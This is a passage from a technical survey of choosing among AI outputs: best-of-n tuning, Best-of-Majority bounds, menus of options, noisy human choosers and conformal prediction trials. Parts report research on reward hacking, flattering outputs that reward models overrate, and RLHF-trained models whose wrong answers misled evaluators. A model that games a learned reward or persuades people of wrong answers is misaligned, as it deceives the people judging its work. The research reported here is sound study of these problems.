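In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) tune how strongly the system favours high learned rewards, and call this hedging. In soft best-of-n, the system generates n outputs and picks one at random, with probability proportional to exp(λ × learned reward). When λ is 0, each output is equally likely to be picked, and a very large λ gives best-of-n. They also propose Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with n set to one plus a draw from a Poisson distribution. It comes very close to the best possible trade-off between a high learned reward and staying near the model's usual outputs.

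Their algorithm, HedgeTune, chooses the setting using a sample of outputs whose utilities are known, perhaps from a stronger and slower judge. It finds the point where more optimisation stops raising the average utility. In one test, they used 60,000 responses to a single summarisation request and altered the learned reward so that, among the top 5% of scores, a higher score meant a lower utility. From about 50 samples onwards, tuned soft best-of-n gave about 10% more utility than ordinary best-of-n. In a more realistic test, they trained reward models on comparisons with 25% label noise, and tuning reached the peak utility and avoided the later decline. When the learned reward was misleading throughout, the best setting ignored it.

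HedgeTune relies on a theorem that expected utility either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once as the number of samples, n, grows. Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded utility, but it is false for some. Suppose outputs are worth 0 in the bottom half of learned rewards, 1 from there to the 99th percentile, 0 in the next 0.999%, and 1 in the top 0.001%. Best-of-n then has an expected utility of 0.49 with one sample, 0.90 with 10, 0.01 with 1,000 and nearly 1 with a million. The theorem holds if utility changes direction at most once as the learned reward rises.

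A tuned setting also depends on the requests used for tuning. It can make the system more cautious in general, but it can't identify the flattering letter in this woman's pool. She may be able to identify it herself if she sees it next to a good one.

### Measuring wins instead of utility

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, argue that squared error is a poor measure for rewards learned from comparisons. Doubling every learned reward changes the squared error but not the output that best-of-N returns. They instead use e_pw, the share of random pairs of outputs that the learned reward puts in the wrong order. They measure success by the win rate, the chance that the returned output is better than a random output from the same model. Ties count as half in both measures. In the three-letter example, e_pw is about 2%, because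 the learned reward is wrong only about pairs with exactly one flattering letter.

On these measures, they prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They also point out that in the experiments by Huang and colleagues, tuned best-of-N mostly did better than InferenceTimePessimism, with either higher accuracy or fewer samples.

Best-of-N still gets worse if N is too large, since its regret bound includes a term of order N × e_pw. Sriraman and Block propose returning a random output from the top 1/M of the pool instead. This makes any output at most about M times as likely as in a single draw from the model, so N can grow without increasing the risk. They prove that this method's regret is also optimal for a well-chosen M, apart from a term of 1/N. With M = 20 and a large pool of the three letters, the top 5% is 80% good letters and 20% flattering ones,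 so the expected utility is 0.8. They also give theoretical cases in which InferenceTimePessimism's win-rate regret is many times larger than this method's.

Win rate doesn't measure how bad a losing output is. A letter that ends the woman's relationship with her brother counts as one loss, the same as a letter with a slightly clumsy last line. Sriraman and Block prove that a low e_pw does not guarantee a small drop in expected utility, so their win-rate result is less reassuring for someone who will send only one letter.

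### Showing the highest-scoring outputs

In the three-letter example, the good letter has one of the two highest scores whenever it is in the pool, so an accurate chooser who sees the top two will pick it. But the flattering letter might come in many wordings, all with the same high score, and these could fill the menu.

| Samples | One output | Menu of two, one flattering letter | Menu of two, many flattering letters |
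|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| 100 | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| 500 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With 500 samples and many wordings, the pool contains about five flattering letters, so a menu of two almost never includes the good letter. A menu of ten would raise her expected utility to 0.97. But with 2,000 samples, there would be about 20 flattering letters, and ten options would no longer be enough.

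*Best-of-Majority* (Di, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this. It measures regret for the best of the k outputs returned, which in effect assumes that the person picks the best one. If the system returns the k highest-scoring outputs from a large pool of N, regret can be of order √(N e_RM²/k), where e_RM is the reward model's error, up to the full range of the reward. This regret shrinks as the system returns more outputs, but grows with the size of the pool.

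Choosing the most frequent answers doesn't solve the problem either. Even with a perfect learned reward, mediocre answers can fill all k places on the menu if the language model writes each of them more often than the best answer.

### Best-of-Majority

Best-of-Majority combines frequency and score:

1. Sample N answers to the request.
2. Group identical answers and calculate each answer's share of the samples.
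3. Discard every answer whose share is below a threshold.
4. Return the k remaining answers with the highest learned rewards, or all of them if fewer than k remain.

The filter removes rare answers, on which the learned reward could be badly wrong. Because e_RM averages over ordinary samples, it limits the error on common answers but allows very large errors on rare ones. In their proof, Di and colleagues set the threshold at 3/(4C*), which is 3.75% when C* is 20. With enough samples, this removes the flattering letter and keeps the good one, which has a probability of 5%, so the woman gets the good letter even if she is shown only one output.

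They prove that the regret is at most

e_opt + 2√(C* e_RM²/k) + 5C* exp(−N/(32C*))

where e_opt is the error in the learned reward of the best answer, C* is 1 divided by the chance that the model writes that answer, and k is the number of answers returned. The last term is the risk that the filter makes a mistake because the sample is too small. With C* = 20, getting it down to 0.01 takes about 5,900 samples, though much smaller pools may work in practice.

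The middle term falls as 1/√k because the limit on average squared error prevents k common answers from all having large errors. Suppose the best answer passes the filter but isn't on the menu. Then all k answers on the menu have learned rewards at least as high as its own, and each makes up at least 1/(4C*) of what the model writes. If all k had errors larger than 2√(C* e_RM²/k), the average squared error would exceed e_RM², so at least one has an error no larger than that. That answer is nearly as good as the best one, and an accurate chooser will do at least as well as picking it.

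Di and colleagues also prove a lower bound of the same order for any method, as long as C* is at least 2k. Suppose the model generates each of M answers with probability 1/C*, and the learned reward gives them all a score of 1. One answer has a utility of 1 and the rest have slightly less, but the system has no way to identify the best one. A menu of k answers will therefore miss it in at least M − k of the M possible cases.

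For e_RM = 0.1 and C* = 20, and leaving out e_opt and the sampling term, the bounds are:

| Options shown (k) | √(C* e_RM²/k) | Upper bound for Best-of-Majority | Lower bound for any method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

The lower bound drops to 0 at k = 20 because at most 20 answers can each make up at least 5% of what the model writes. A system with access to these shares could show all of those answers, which would guarantee that the best one is included. At most 26 answers can pass the filter's 3.75% threshold, so a menu of 26 has room for all of them.

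These constants are too loose to prove that a short menu is better than a single output. The upper bound for five options is 0.40, while the best single-output method might have a worst-case regret of only 0.22. The upper bound falls below 0.22 only with 17 or more options. The theorems establish how regret changes with k, but experiments are needed to determine whether three or four options are worth showing.

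### Results on mathematics problems

Di and colleagues tested the method with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and AceMath-7B-RM, a reward model for mathematics. They sampled 2,000 answers per problem for GSM8K, and 500 for MATH-500 and for AIME24, a set of competition problems. They grouped mathematically equivalent answers and gave each group the average of its learned rewards. A problem counts as solved if any of the k answers is right. With a threshold of 0.5%, the percentages solved were:

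| Problems | Method | k = 1 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Highest learned reward | 83.6 | 91.5 | 92.4 | 93.3 |
| GSM8K | Most frequent | 82.7 | 91.2 | 93.0 | 93.0 |
| GSM8K | Best-of-Majority | 85.3 | 92.1 | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| MATH-500 | Highest learned reward | 83.6 | 88.8 | 89.2 | 90.0 |
| MATH-500 | Most frequent | 86.4 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 90.0 |
| MATH-500 | Best-of-Majority | 86.8 | 89.6 | 89.8 | 90.2 |
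| AIME24 | Highest learned reward | 53.3 | 63.3 | 70.0 | 73.3 |
| AIME24 | Most frequent | 36.7 | 46.7 | 46.7 | 60.0 |
| AIME24 | Best-of-Majority | 53.3 | 70.0 | 70.0 | 70.0 |

Returning three answers instead of one usually improved scores more than changing the method did. On GSM8K, for example, Best-of-Majority scored 1.7 points higher than choosing the answer with the highest learned reward at k = 1, but returning three answers instead of one added 6.8 points. AIME24 has 30 problems, so Best-of-Majority's seven-point advantage there at k = 3 is a difference of only two problems.

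The filter can also remove right answers. With ten answers, Best-of-Majority did slightly worse on GSM8K and AIME24 than selecting by highest learned reward. Its error rate also fell more slowly than 1/√k, where k is the number of answers offered. On MATH-500 it fell from 13.2% with one answer to 9.8% with ten, while dividing by √10 would give 4.2%. Offering more answers can't help with problems for which no right answer passes the filter.

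All these scores assume that the chooser finds the right answer whenever it is among the outputs. A benchmark can check each answer automatically, but a person might have to solve the problem to know which one to pick. People may also overrate the same outputs that the reward model overrates, such as the flattering letter.

### Outputs that seldom repeat

The proof assumes a unique best answer that the model writes reasonably often. Hundreds of worked solutions to a maths problem can end in the same number, but a language model will hardly ever write the same letter twice. If all 500 letters in a pool differ, each has a share of 0.2%, and a threshold of 0.5% removes them all. The bound also becomes useless, because if the model has a one-in-a-billion chance of writing the best letter, C* is a billion and e_RM would have to be tiny for the bound to be below 1.

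A system could instead group similar letters, as Di and colleagues group equivalent answers, treating the warm letters as one answer and the plain letters as another. The bound would then apply if all the letters in a group had the same utility, but the woman may care about a single sentence that the grouping ignores. Di and colleagues leave the case of several equally good answers to future work.

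Filtering by frequency is also riskier for letters than for maths answers. A rare maths answer is often wrong, so discarding it usually loses little. A letter that asks after her brother's children may be rare only because few people would include that in a refusal. The filter would remove it along with the flattering letters, even if it is the one she wants.

Other parts of the argument carry over better. The reward model is still less reliable on unusual letters, so a system could penalise unfamiliar outputs, as Yu and colleagues do, without requiring exact repeats. It could then show several of the remaining letters, though the square-root guarantee doesn't cover this combination of cautious scoring and menus.

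Neither caution nor a longer list reliably helps if the learned reward underrates the best output. Di and colleagues prove that no method can avoid this error, e_opt, in the worst case, even with k options, as long as C* is at least 2k. Suppose the learned reward scores the letter about the children 0.3 too low and scores many other letters correctly, all just above that letter's score. A menu of the highest-scoring letters will contain only those others, each about 0.3 worse for her. With e_RM = 0.1 and C* = 20, e_opt can be as large as 0.45. Going from one option to 20 reduces the middle term of the bound from 0.89 to 0.20 but leaves e_opt unchanged.

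A menu built from several plausible utilities is more likely to include an underrated letter, because one of those utilities may score it highly even if their average doesn't. This advantage disappears if all the utilities share the same error, which can happen with an ensemble.

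## What changes when the chooser makes mistakes

The menu of A and B is worth 1.0 only if the woman always picks the letter that is better for her. If she is tired or reads too quickly, she will sometimes pick the other one. EUS then has to average over her possible picks as well as over the posterior:

EUS(S) = E[ Σ P(x) · u(x) ]

The sum runs over the options x in the menu S, and P(x) is the probability that a chooser with utility function u picks x. The error-free formula is the special case in which the chooser picks the best option with probability 1.

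### Two models of choice noise

Viappiani and Boutilier analyse two models of P(x). In the constant-error model, the chooser picks each option other than the best with the same small probability, β. With k options she picks the best with probability 1 − (k − 1)β, so

EUS(S) = E[ (1 − (k − 1)β) · max u(x) + β · (sum of the other utilities) ]

In the logistic model, the probability of a pick rises with the option's utility:

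P(x) = exp(γu(x)) / Σ exp(γu(y))

Here the sum runs over every option y on the menu, and γ is the precision of the choice. At γ = 0 the chooser picks at random, and at a very high γ she almost never makes a mistake. With two options, the formula is the Bradley–Terry formula with every utility multiplied by γ.

Under the constant-error model, the chooser is as likely to send a terrible letter as one that is nearly as good as the best, whereas under the logistic model she often confuses letters of similar quality but rarely picks a terrible one.

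The table applies both models to the four letters and treats the two accounts of her taste as equally likely. Letter A is warm, B is plain, C is the compromise, and D is a clumsier copy of C.

| Shown | No errors | β = 10% | Logistic, γ = 3 | Logistic, γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C alone | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| A and B | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| A and C | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
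| A, B and C | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| A, B, C and D | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.66 |

A and B remain the best menu in every column, but for a chooser who makes errors, each extra letter now lowers the value.

The effect of a precision of 1 depends on the scale of the utilities. In the first version of this example, the warm and plain letters were each worth 3 to someone with the matching taste and 0 otherwise. With γ = 1, she picks the letter that suits her 95% of the time, and the menu is worth 2.86 out of 3. The scale of a fitted reward reflects how consistent her earlier answers were, so using it to predict her pick assumes that she chooses between letters to her brother as carefully as she compared work emails.

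### The accuracy a menu needs

For a menu of two, let H be the average utility of whichever option is better for the chooser and L the average utility of the other one. If she picks the better option with probability a, the menu is worth aH + (1 − a)L. It beats a single output with expected utility U when

a > (U − L) / (H − L)

For A and B, H is 1 and L is 0, so the menu is worth a, her chance of picking correctly. The single best output is still worth 0.6 or the probability of the more likely account, whichever is higher, so the menu is better only if a exceeds both. A system that is 90% sure she values warmth should also offer the plain letter only if she picks correctly more than 90% of the time.

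For C and D, H equals U, so the required accuracy is 100%, and even a perfect chooser only breaks even.

In the logistic model, adding an option leaves the odds between the existing ones unchanged, so under any one utility function the new menu's value is a weighted average of the old menu's value and the new option's utility. A new option therefore helps only if it is better than what she would have got on average without it. With γ = 1, the menu of A and B is worth 0.73 under either account, so adding C, worth 0.6, lowers the menu's value to 0.69. Real choosers don't always keep these odds fixed, because of context effects.

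This weakens the earlier argument for including C as insurance against a taste that neither account describes. Suppose again that with probability q she has such a taste, which makes A and B worthless to her but leaves the value of C unchanged. With γ = 1, adding C helps only if q is above 13%, and above 22% the system does better to send C alone.

Errors also make good menus harder to find. Viappiani and Boutilier prove that EUS still has diminishing returns under constant error, but adding options can lower it. The best guarantee they give for a greedy method drops from 63% of the optimum to 37%. Under logistic noise, EUS may not have diminishing returns.

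### How much logistic noise can cost

Suppose two options differ in utility by z. The chooser picks the worse one with probability 1/(1 + exp(γz)) and loses z when she does, so her expected loss is

z / (1 + exp(γz))

Viappiani and Boutilier illustrate this with three pairs of options at a precision of 3:

| Utilities of the two options | Chance of picking the worse one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
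| 1 and 0.99 | 49% | 0.005 |
| 0.66 and 0.33 | 27% | 0.089 |
| 1 and 0 | 5% | 0.047 |

When the options are almost equal, the chooser is nearly guessing, but a wrong choice does little harm. Mistakes between options that are far apart do more harm but are rare. Mistakes do the most harm on average when the difference is moderate, because the chooser can still miss it and it is large enough to matter.

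To find the peak, set the derivative of the loss to zero, which gives (γz − 1) · exp(γz − 1) = 1/e. The Lambert function W answers equations of this kind: W(y) is the number w for which w · exp(w) = y. So the worst difference is z = (1 + W(1/e))/γ, or about 1.28/γ, and substituting it back gives a loss of W(1/e)/γ, or about 0.28/γ. For k options, Viappiani and Boutilier prove that the loss is at most

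W((k − 1)/e) / γ

At a precision of 1, this limit is 0.28 for two options, 0.46 for three and 1.10 for ten. In the worst case, one option is best and the other k − 1 are all worse by the same moderate amount. The limit holds for every utility function, so it also holds on average over any posterior.

When γ is 1, the loss from mistakes is largest, at 0.28, if the two outputs differ by 1.28. The letters A and B differ by 1, so their menu loses almost as much, 0.27. The bound also gives a quick test of whether a menu of two is still better than the single best output. If the menu would gain G with an error-free chooser, it is still better when γ is above 0.28/G. For A and B, G is 0.4, so a γ of 0.7 is enough. The exact threshold is lower, about 0.41, where she picks correctly 60% of the time.

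A system can also use the bound when it doesn't know how noisy the chooser is. If it shows the menu that would be best for an error-free chooser, the result falls short of the best possible menu by at most W((k − 1)/e)/γ. In the earlier example of five items with an unknown weight w between 0 and 1, items 1 and 4 are the best pair for an error-free chooser. They are still the best pair at γ = 10, where they are worth 0.66. At γ = 1 they are worth 0.544, less than the 0.555 for items 1 and 2, which have the two highest expected utilities. The order changes because a very noisy chooser gets something close to the average of what she sees. At this noise level, showing items 1 and 2 is only slightly better than showing item 2 alone, which is worth 0.55.

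### Two imperfect rankings

In these calculations the system knows its own uncertainty and only the chooser makes mistakes. In *When Are Two Lists Better than One?*, Donahue, Gollapudi and Kollias (2023) let both make mistakes and study when the two together find the best item more often than either could alone. The system ranks n items with some error and shows its top k, and the person picks whichever of those comes highest in her own ranking, which also contains errors.

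Suppose there are three letters, and the system ranks the worst first, the best second and the middling one third. The woman, judging independently, ranks the middling one first, the best second and the worst third. Each would choose wrongly alone. But the system shows her only its top two, which leaves out the middling letter she would have chosen, and she picks the best over the worst. Her choice can also make the result worse than the system's own, when the system ranks the best letter first and she picks another.

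Which of these happens more often depends on how the errors arise. Donahue and colleagues mainly use the Mallows model, in which every pair of items in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by exp(−φ), where φ measures accuracy. With three letters and φ = 1 for both, the system and the woman each rank the best letter first 66.5% of the time. The calculation for a menu of two is as follows:

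- The menu contains the best and middling letters 66.5% of the time, and she then picks the best one 73.1% of the time.
- It contains the best and worst letters 24.5% of the time, and she then picks the best one 84.4% of the time.
- It leaves out the best letter the remaining 9% of the time.

Together these give 69.3%, nearly three points more than either alone. Donahue and colleagues prove that a menu of two always improves on both when they are equally accurate and their errors are independent, for any number of items n. In their simulations, other menu sizes between one and n can also improve on both.

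When the person and the system differ in accuracy, the person's accuracy matters more. With three items and two shown, a person with φ = 1.3 still gains from a system whose φ is as low as 1. A more accurate system gains from a less accurate person only if their accuracy is almost equal. For values of φ up to 1, Donahue and colleagues guarantee a gain only while the system's φ is at most 1% higher than the person's, and a system with φ of at least 1 never gains if its φ is higher by 0.15 or more. Improving the person's accuracy directly raises the chance of picking the best item, while improving the system's makes that item more likely to be shown, which soon becomes nearly certain. So a system that judges clearly better than the person should return one output. The person usually judges better on questions of taste, but may not on a proof or a medical diagnosis.

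### Anchoring

Independence fails if the person sees the system's ranking before forming her own. Donahue and colleagues model this anchoring with a weight between 0 and 1. At 0, her errors scatter around the true order. At 1, they scatter around the order the system shows, as though it were the truth. Their formula gives these results for the three letters:

| Weight on the system's ranking | Chance of ending with the best letter |
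|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% |
| 0.25 | 66.1% |
| 0.5 | 62.4% |
| 1 | 55.2% |
| System alone | 66.5% |

In this example, a weight of a quarter is enough to cancel the benefit. Donahue and colleagues prove that with full anchoring, the menu does worse than the system alone for any menu size and any accuracy levels. The person then adds no knowledge of her own, only random departures from the system's order. With five items and partial anchoring, their simulations show a benefit only if the weight is small or the menu is short.

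A system can reduce the pull of its ranking by shuffling the options and hiding their scores, so the woman doesn't know which letter it ranks first. But Donahue and colleagues point out that the person's and the system's errors can also be correlated because both rely on the same information, and shuffling doesn't remove that correlation.

### When a worse alternative makes the choice easier

If the chooser makes mistakes, a system that shares her preferences exactly may not build the best menu for her. *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences* (Song, Shahkar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a driver, Alice, with three possible routes, of which only the best has any value to her. When she chooses between the best and second-best routes, she picks the wrong one 10% of the time. A system with her true preferences would show her those two, so she would have a 90% chance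 of choosing the best route. A misaligned system that ranks the third route above the second would show her the best and the third. She never confuses those, so she would always take the best route.

The peak in the loss from logistic noise explains this. Once an alternative is more than about 1.28/γ below the best option, making it even worse lowers the expected loss, because the chooser rejects it more reliably. Closer to the best option, making the alternative worse raises the loss. Song and colleagues find that swapping two options in the system's ranking is sure to hurt if both are within about 1.27/γ of the best, which is essentially the same turning point.

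In general, they prove that putting two of the least valuable options in the wrong order helps the chooser, while moving her favourite below something less valuable hurts her. In between, misalignment helps if one option is far more valuable than the two misordered ones, the person is reasonably accurate, and the misordered options are far apart in her ranking. It hurts if her choices are very noisy or if both misordered options are nearly as good as the best.

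In one of their examples, four options are worth 100, 2, 1 and 1, and a person's rankings follow the Mallows model with φ = 1. If she sees the first two options, she picks the best one 73% of the time and gets 73.6 on average. If she sees the first and third, she picks the best one 84% of the time and gets 84.6. A system that mistakenly prefers the third option to the second shows her the better pair more often. But if the second option were worth 90, the first pair would give her 97.3 on average, and the same mistake would lower her average by about 13 points whenever it changed which pair she saw.

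The result matters when a system has to show several options because the user's taste is unknown. If it were known, the system could return the best option alone. A and B suit this case well because each is worthless to the person who wants the other. With a precision of 3, a woman who values warmth picks A over B 95% of the time, but A over the compromise only 77%.

Song and colleagues also consider one system serving many people, and ask whether everyone does better with its menus than by choosing alone from all the options. If 99% of people share one taste and 1% have the opposite taste, the menu with the highest average utility may contain nothing for the minority. Making the menus somewhat random, so that they sometimes include an option for the minority, can help the minority a lot. The majority loses little, because its members usually recognise that the option isn't for them.

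### Errors the chooser shares with the learned reward

The benefit of having two imperfect judges, the learned reward and the chooser, depends on their making different mistakes. That is doubtful here because the learned reward was trained on human judgements, possibly the chooser's own. If people tend to overrate flattering letters, the learned reward will probably score those letters too highly, and the chooser may pick one for the same reason.

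In the earlier pool of 100 letters, returning the highest-scoring one gave an average utility of 1.8, and letting an accurate chooser pick from the top five gave 2.3. A chooser who shares all the scorer's errors will pick the highest-scoring letter and also average 1.8, so the menu doesn't help her. One who picks at random from the five will average about 1.4, so random errors can make the menu worse than a single output.

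A menu has less of an advantage over a cautious method of returning one output than over best-of-N. In the example with ordinary, good and flattering letters, when a pool of 500 has a single flattering wording, the top-two menu contains the good letter and the flattering one. If the person picks the flattering letter with probability f, the menu is worth 1 − f. Best-of-N almost always returns the flattering letter, so the menu can hardly do worse. But InferenceTimePessimism, which limits how strongly the system favours high scores, reached a value of 0.83, so the menu beats it only if f is below 17%.

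People and reward models share some kinds of error more than others. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length or jargon, and compared reward models' preferences with the majority vote of three people on 100 pairs per feature. Across the five features and all the models, the model disagreed with the majority in 39.4% of cases. The disagreement rate was over half for vague responses and unnecessary jargon, but only about 15% for list formatting. A person choosing between a vague letter and a specific one would therefore often correct the reward model, but she would probably share its preference for bullet points. That preference need not be a mistake, since the votes record what people preferred and some readers find lists useful.

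In their results for flattery, reward models and people favoured the more agreeable response at similar rates but disagreed substantially about individual pairs, so similar average biases don't prove that they make the same errors. Language models that compared responses directly favoured the more agreeable response far more often, 75–85% of the time compared with about 50% for people.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people prefer more agreeable responses, using three large sets of human comparisons. It took the share of pairs in which the preferred response was more agreeable and subtracted the share in which it was less agreeable. The differences were 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and much of this came from cases where agreeing was appropriate, which is evidence against a general weakness for flattery. But on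 moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers to their own questions, and −2.3 in Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries. A letter about a family loan is closer to the Chatbot Arena case, since the woman is judging a text about her own quarrel.

People tend to like flattering systems. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated the quality of sycophantic responses 9% higher than others and trusted the system more. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) tested a choice closer to a menu. In one of its experiments, 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI, then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI was chosen 54.6% of the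 time, compared with 33% expected by chance. Those who chose it were more likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely to say that it gave the most useful advice. They may have chosen correctly if they wanted company, but if usefulness is what matters, a menu would have guided many of them no better than a reward for approval.

More flattery doesn't always increase satisfaction. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), two sycophantic versions of an AI did not score above the unmodified version, which had an average satisfaction of 4.41. A version instructed to be objective scored lower, at 3.76.

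### Approving persuasive but wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training against a learned reward produces outputs that also fool people. A language model answered questions about long stories and argued for its answers, and evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer with the story in front of them. Training with a reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes raised the share of answers that evaluators approved by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed accuracy. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators' approval of its answers rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a similar test, approval of wrong computer programs rose by 18.3 points.

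In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a post on ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll dispute how much this shows about ordinary training. They found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to identify the right answer. The reward model didn't see the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. When they supplied the full stories and used a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, and the model no longer gained reward at the expense of accuracy. They reran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the tests with people. They accept that the general risk is real.

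The criticism means the size of the increase isn't a reliable guide to ordinary training, but evaluators were already approving nearly half of the wrong answers before the study's training began. The flawed set-up also resembles the letter to the brother in that the reward model has no information about him, so it too can score only how a letter reads. The woman does know him, so she has a way to catch the reward model's errors if she takes the time.

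Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, studied people who lacked that advantage. High-school graduates judged AI answers to hard exam problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement. Each group of 25 saw a different kind of explanation:

| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgements |
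|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 54% |
| An argument in favour | 75% | 58% | 58% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 60% |

An argument in favour of an answer made people more willing to accept it, whether it was right or wrong. Only showing arguments both for and against made people less willing to accept wrong answers. The groups were small, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

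Judging one answer is a different task from picking between two, but if people picked with the same 54–60% accuracy, offering A and B would be no better than offering the compromise alone. If the options come with explanations, each explanation should include the case against its option, because persuasive arguments in favour of every option could make the weakest letter as easy to accept as the best.

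## Experiments with people choosing from short lists

Most of the large experiments on how often people choose well from a short list use classification tasks, in which a person picks a label for a picture or a text and exactly one label counts as right. The short list, called a prediction set, comes from a classifier, a model that gives each possible label a probability.

The usual way to build these sets is conformal prediction, which lets the length of the list vary:

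1. Run the classifier on examples with known labels and record the probability it gives each right label.
2. Find the cutoff that the right label reaches in a chosen share of these examples, such as 95%.
3. For each new example, show every label whose probability reaches the cutoff.

Suppose the cutoff is 0.2. If the classifier gives a clear photograph a 0.9 probability of showing a dog, the set contains only "dog". If it gives a blurred photograph probabilities of 0.5 for dog, 0.3 for cat and 0.1 for bear, the set contains "dog" and "cat". About 95% of sets will contain the right label as long as new examples resemble the old ones, though the share can be lower for some kinds of picture.

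If the right label is worth 1 and the others 0, a person who chooses without error gets 1 whenever the right label is on the list. EUS is then the sum of the listed labels' probabilities, so the best policy is to list the k most probable labels. That policy is not the best one for letters. Trials of prediction sets therefore test how well people pick from a list, but not whether a system should offer the warm and plain letters rather than two similar compromises.

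### Short lists compared with no help

Cresswell, Sui and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, ran a randomised trial with 450 people, 50 for each combination of task and type of help. Participants had to name an object in a photograph shown for 0.22 seconds, the emotion in a Reddit comment, or the type of thing a name in a Wikipedia sentence refers to. For each task, one group had no help, another saw the classifier's three most probable labels, and a third saw a conformal set. The two kinds of list contained the right label about equally often, and participants could also choose a label that wasn't listed.

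| Task | Possible labels | Classifier's first label right | Average conformal set | Sets with the right label | Gain over no help | Gain over three labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 20 | 83.3% | 1.68 | 94.1% | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Emotions | 10 | 67.2% | 2.49 | 91.8% | 1.0 | 0.4 |
| Names | 20 | 91.1% | 1.82 | 98.2% | 1.0 | 0.7 |

The last two columns give the gain in accuracy from conformal sets, measured in standard deviations between participants. On emotions, for example, people with conformal sets were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for people with three labels. The sets had no consistent effect on speed and made people significantly faster only on names.

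Conformal sets could be more helpful because they are shorter on average or because their length warns people about difficult cases, and the trial can't separate these explanations. In a follow-up on emotions, Cresswell and colleagues lengthened the average set from 2.49 labels to 2.77, and accuracy fell to 56.9%. People were about as accurate as before at each set length, but fewer sets had only one label, and people did best on those. This is a reason not to fix the length of a menu in advance. If the system is nearly certain which letter the woman wants, it can show her just that one.

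The trial had no group that saw a single suggestion, but someone who always accepted the classifier's first label would match the classifier's accuracy. On emotions and names, that would have been more accurate than the people with conformal sets were. On objects, people with sets did better than the classifier, but so did people with no help.

In the emotions task, someone who always picks from the set needs to find the right label in 73% of the sets that contain it (67.2/91.8) to match the classifier. Participants found it in at most 64% (59.1/91.8). The scoring may partly explain the gap, since the "right" emotion is the one that earlier annotators chose, and the classifier had trained on such annotations. A participant who read a comment differently was marked wrong, even if the reading was reasonable.

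### Short lists compared with one suggestion

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, included a group that saw a single suggestion. They asked 600 people to label 16 photographs each, choosing from 1,000 labels using a search tool. Accuracy was 41% with no help, 63% with one suggestion, 64% with ten and 66% with a conformal set. Participants could also choose labels that weren't suggested. The groups with one and ten suggestions also saw the classifier's probabilities, so the groups differed in more than the number of options.

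Always accepting the classifier's first label would have given about 58% accuracy on the mix of photographs each participant saw. People who saw that label and could override it scored about five points higher, and showing people a set of labels instead added only three more points. Much of the benefit of involving a person therefore came from letting them reject a bad output, which doesn't require offering several.

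Even these gains depend on an unusually hard mix. Twelve of the 16 photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added, and half of all the photographs were hard for the classifier. On ordinary photographs from the same collection, its first label is right 82.5% of the time. The results varied greatly with the type of photograph:

| Photographs | Average set | First label right | One suggestion | Ten suggestions | Conformal set |
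|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, hard, shorter sets | 8 | 40% | 55.6% | 64.5% | 74.2% |
| Altered, easy | 17 | 100% | 89.6% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| Altered, hard, shorter sets | 30 | 0% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| Altered, hard, longer sets | 91 | 10% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

Showing alternatives lowered accuracy by 10 points when the first label was right. When the first label was usually wrong, a set raised accuracy by 10 to 28 points over a single suggestion. A menu of AI outputs is a similar hedge, which hurts when the single best output is good and helps when it is bad. But in the last row, people with no help scored 52.2%, so the set only avoided the harm caused by showing one or ten bad suggestions.

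People also overlooked correct options. On ordinary photographs, the right label was among the options for 60% of the wrong answers from people shown a set, and 80% of those from people shown ten suggestions.

A list may also discourage people from looking beyond it. On ordinary photographs, 39% of the people with one suggestion took every answer from what they were offered, compared with 95% of those with ten suggestions and 90% of those with a set. Part of the difference arises because a longer list is more likely to contain the answer. Still, a woman offered four letters may be less inclined to write her own or ask for another than if she were offered one she disliked.

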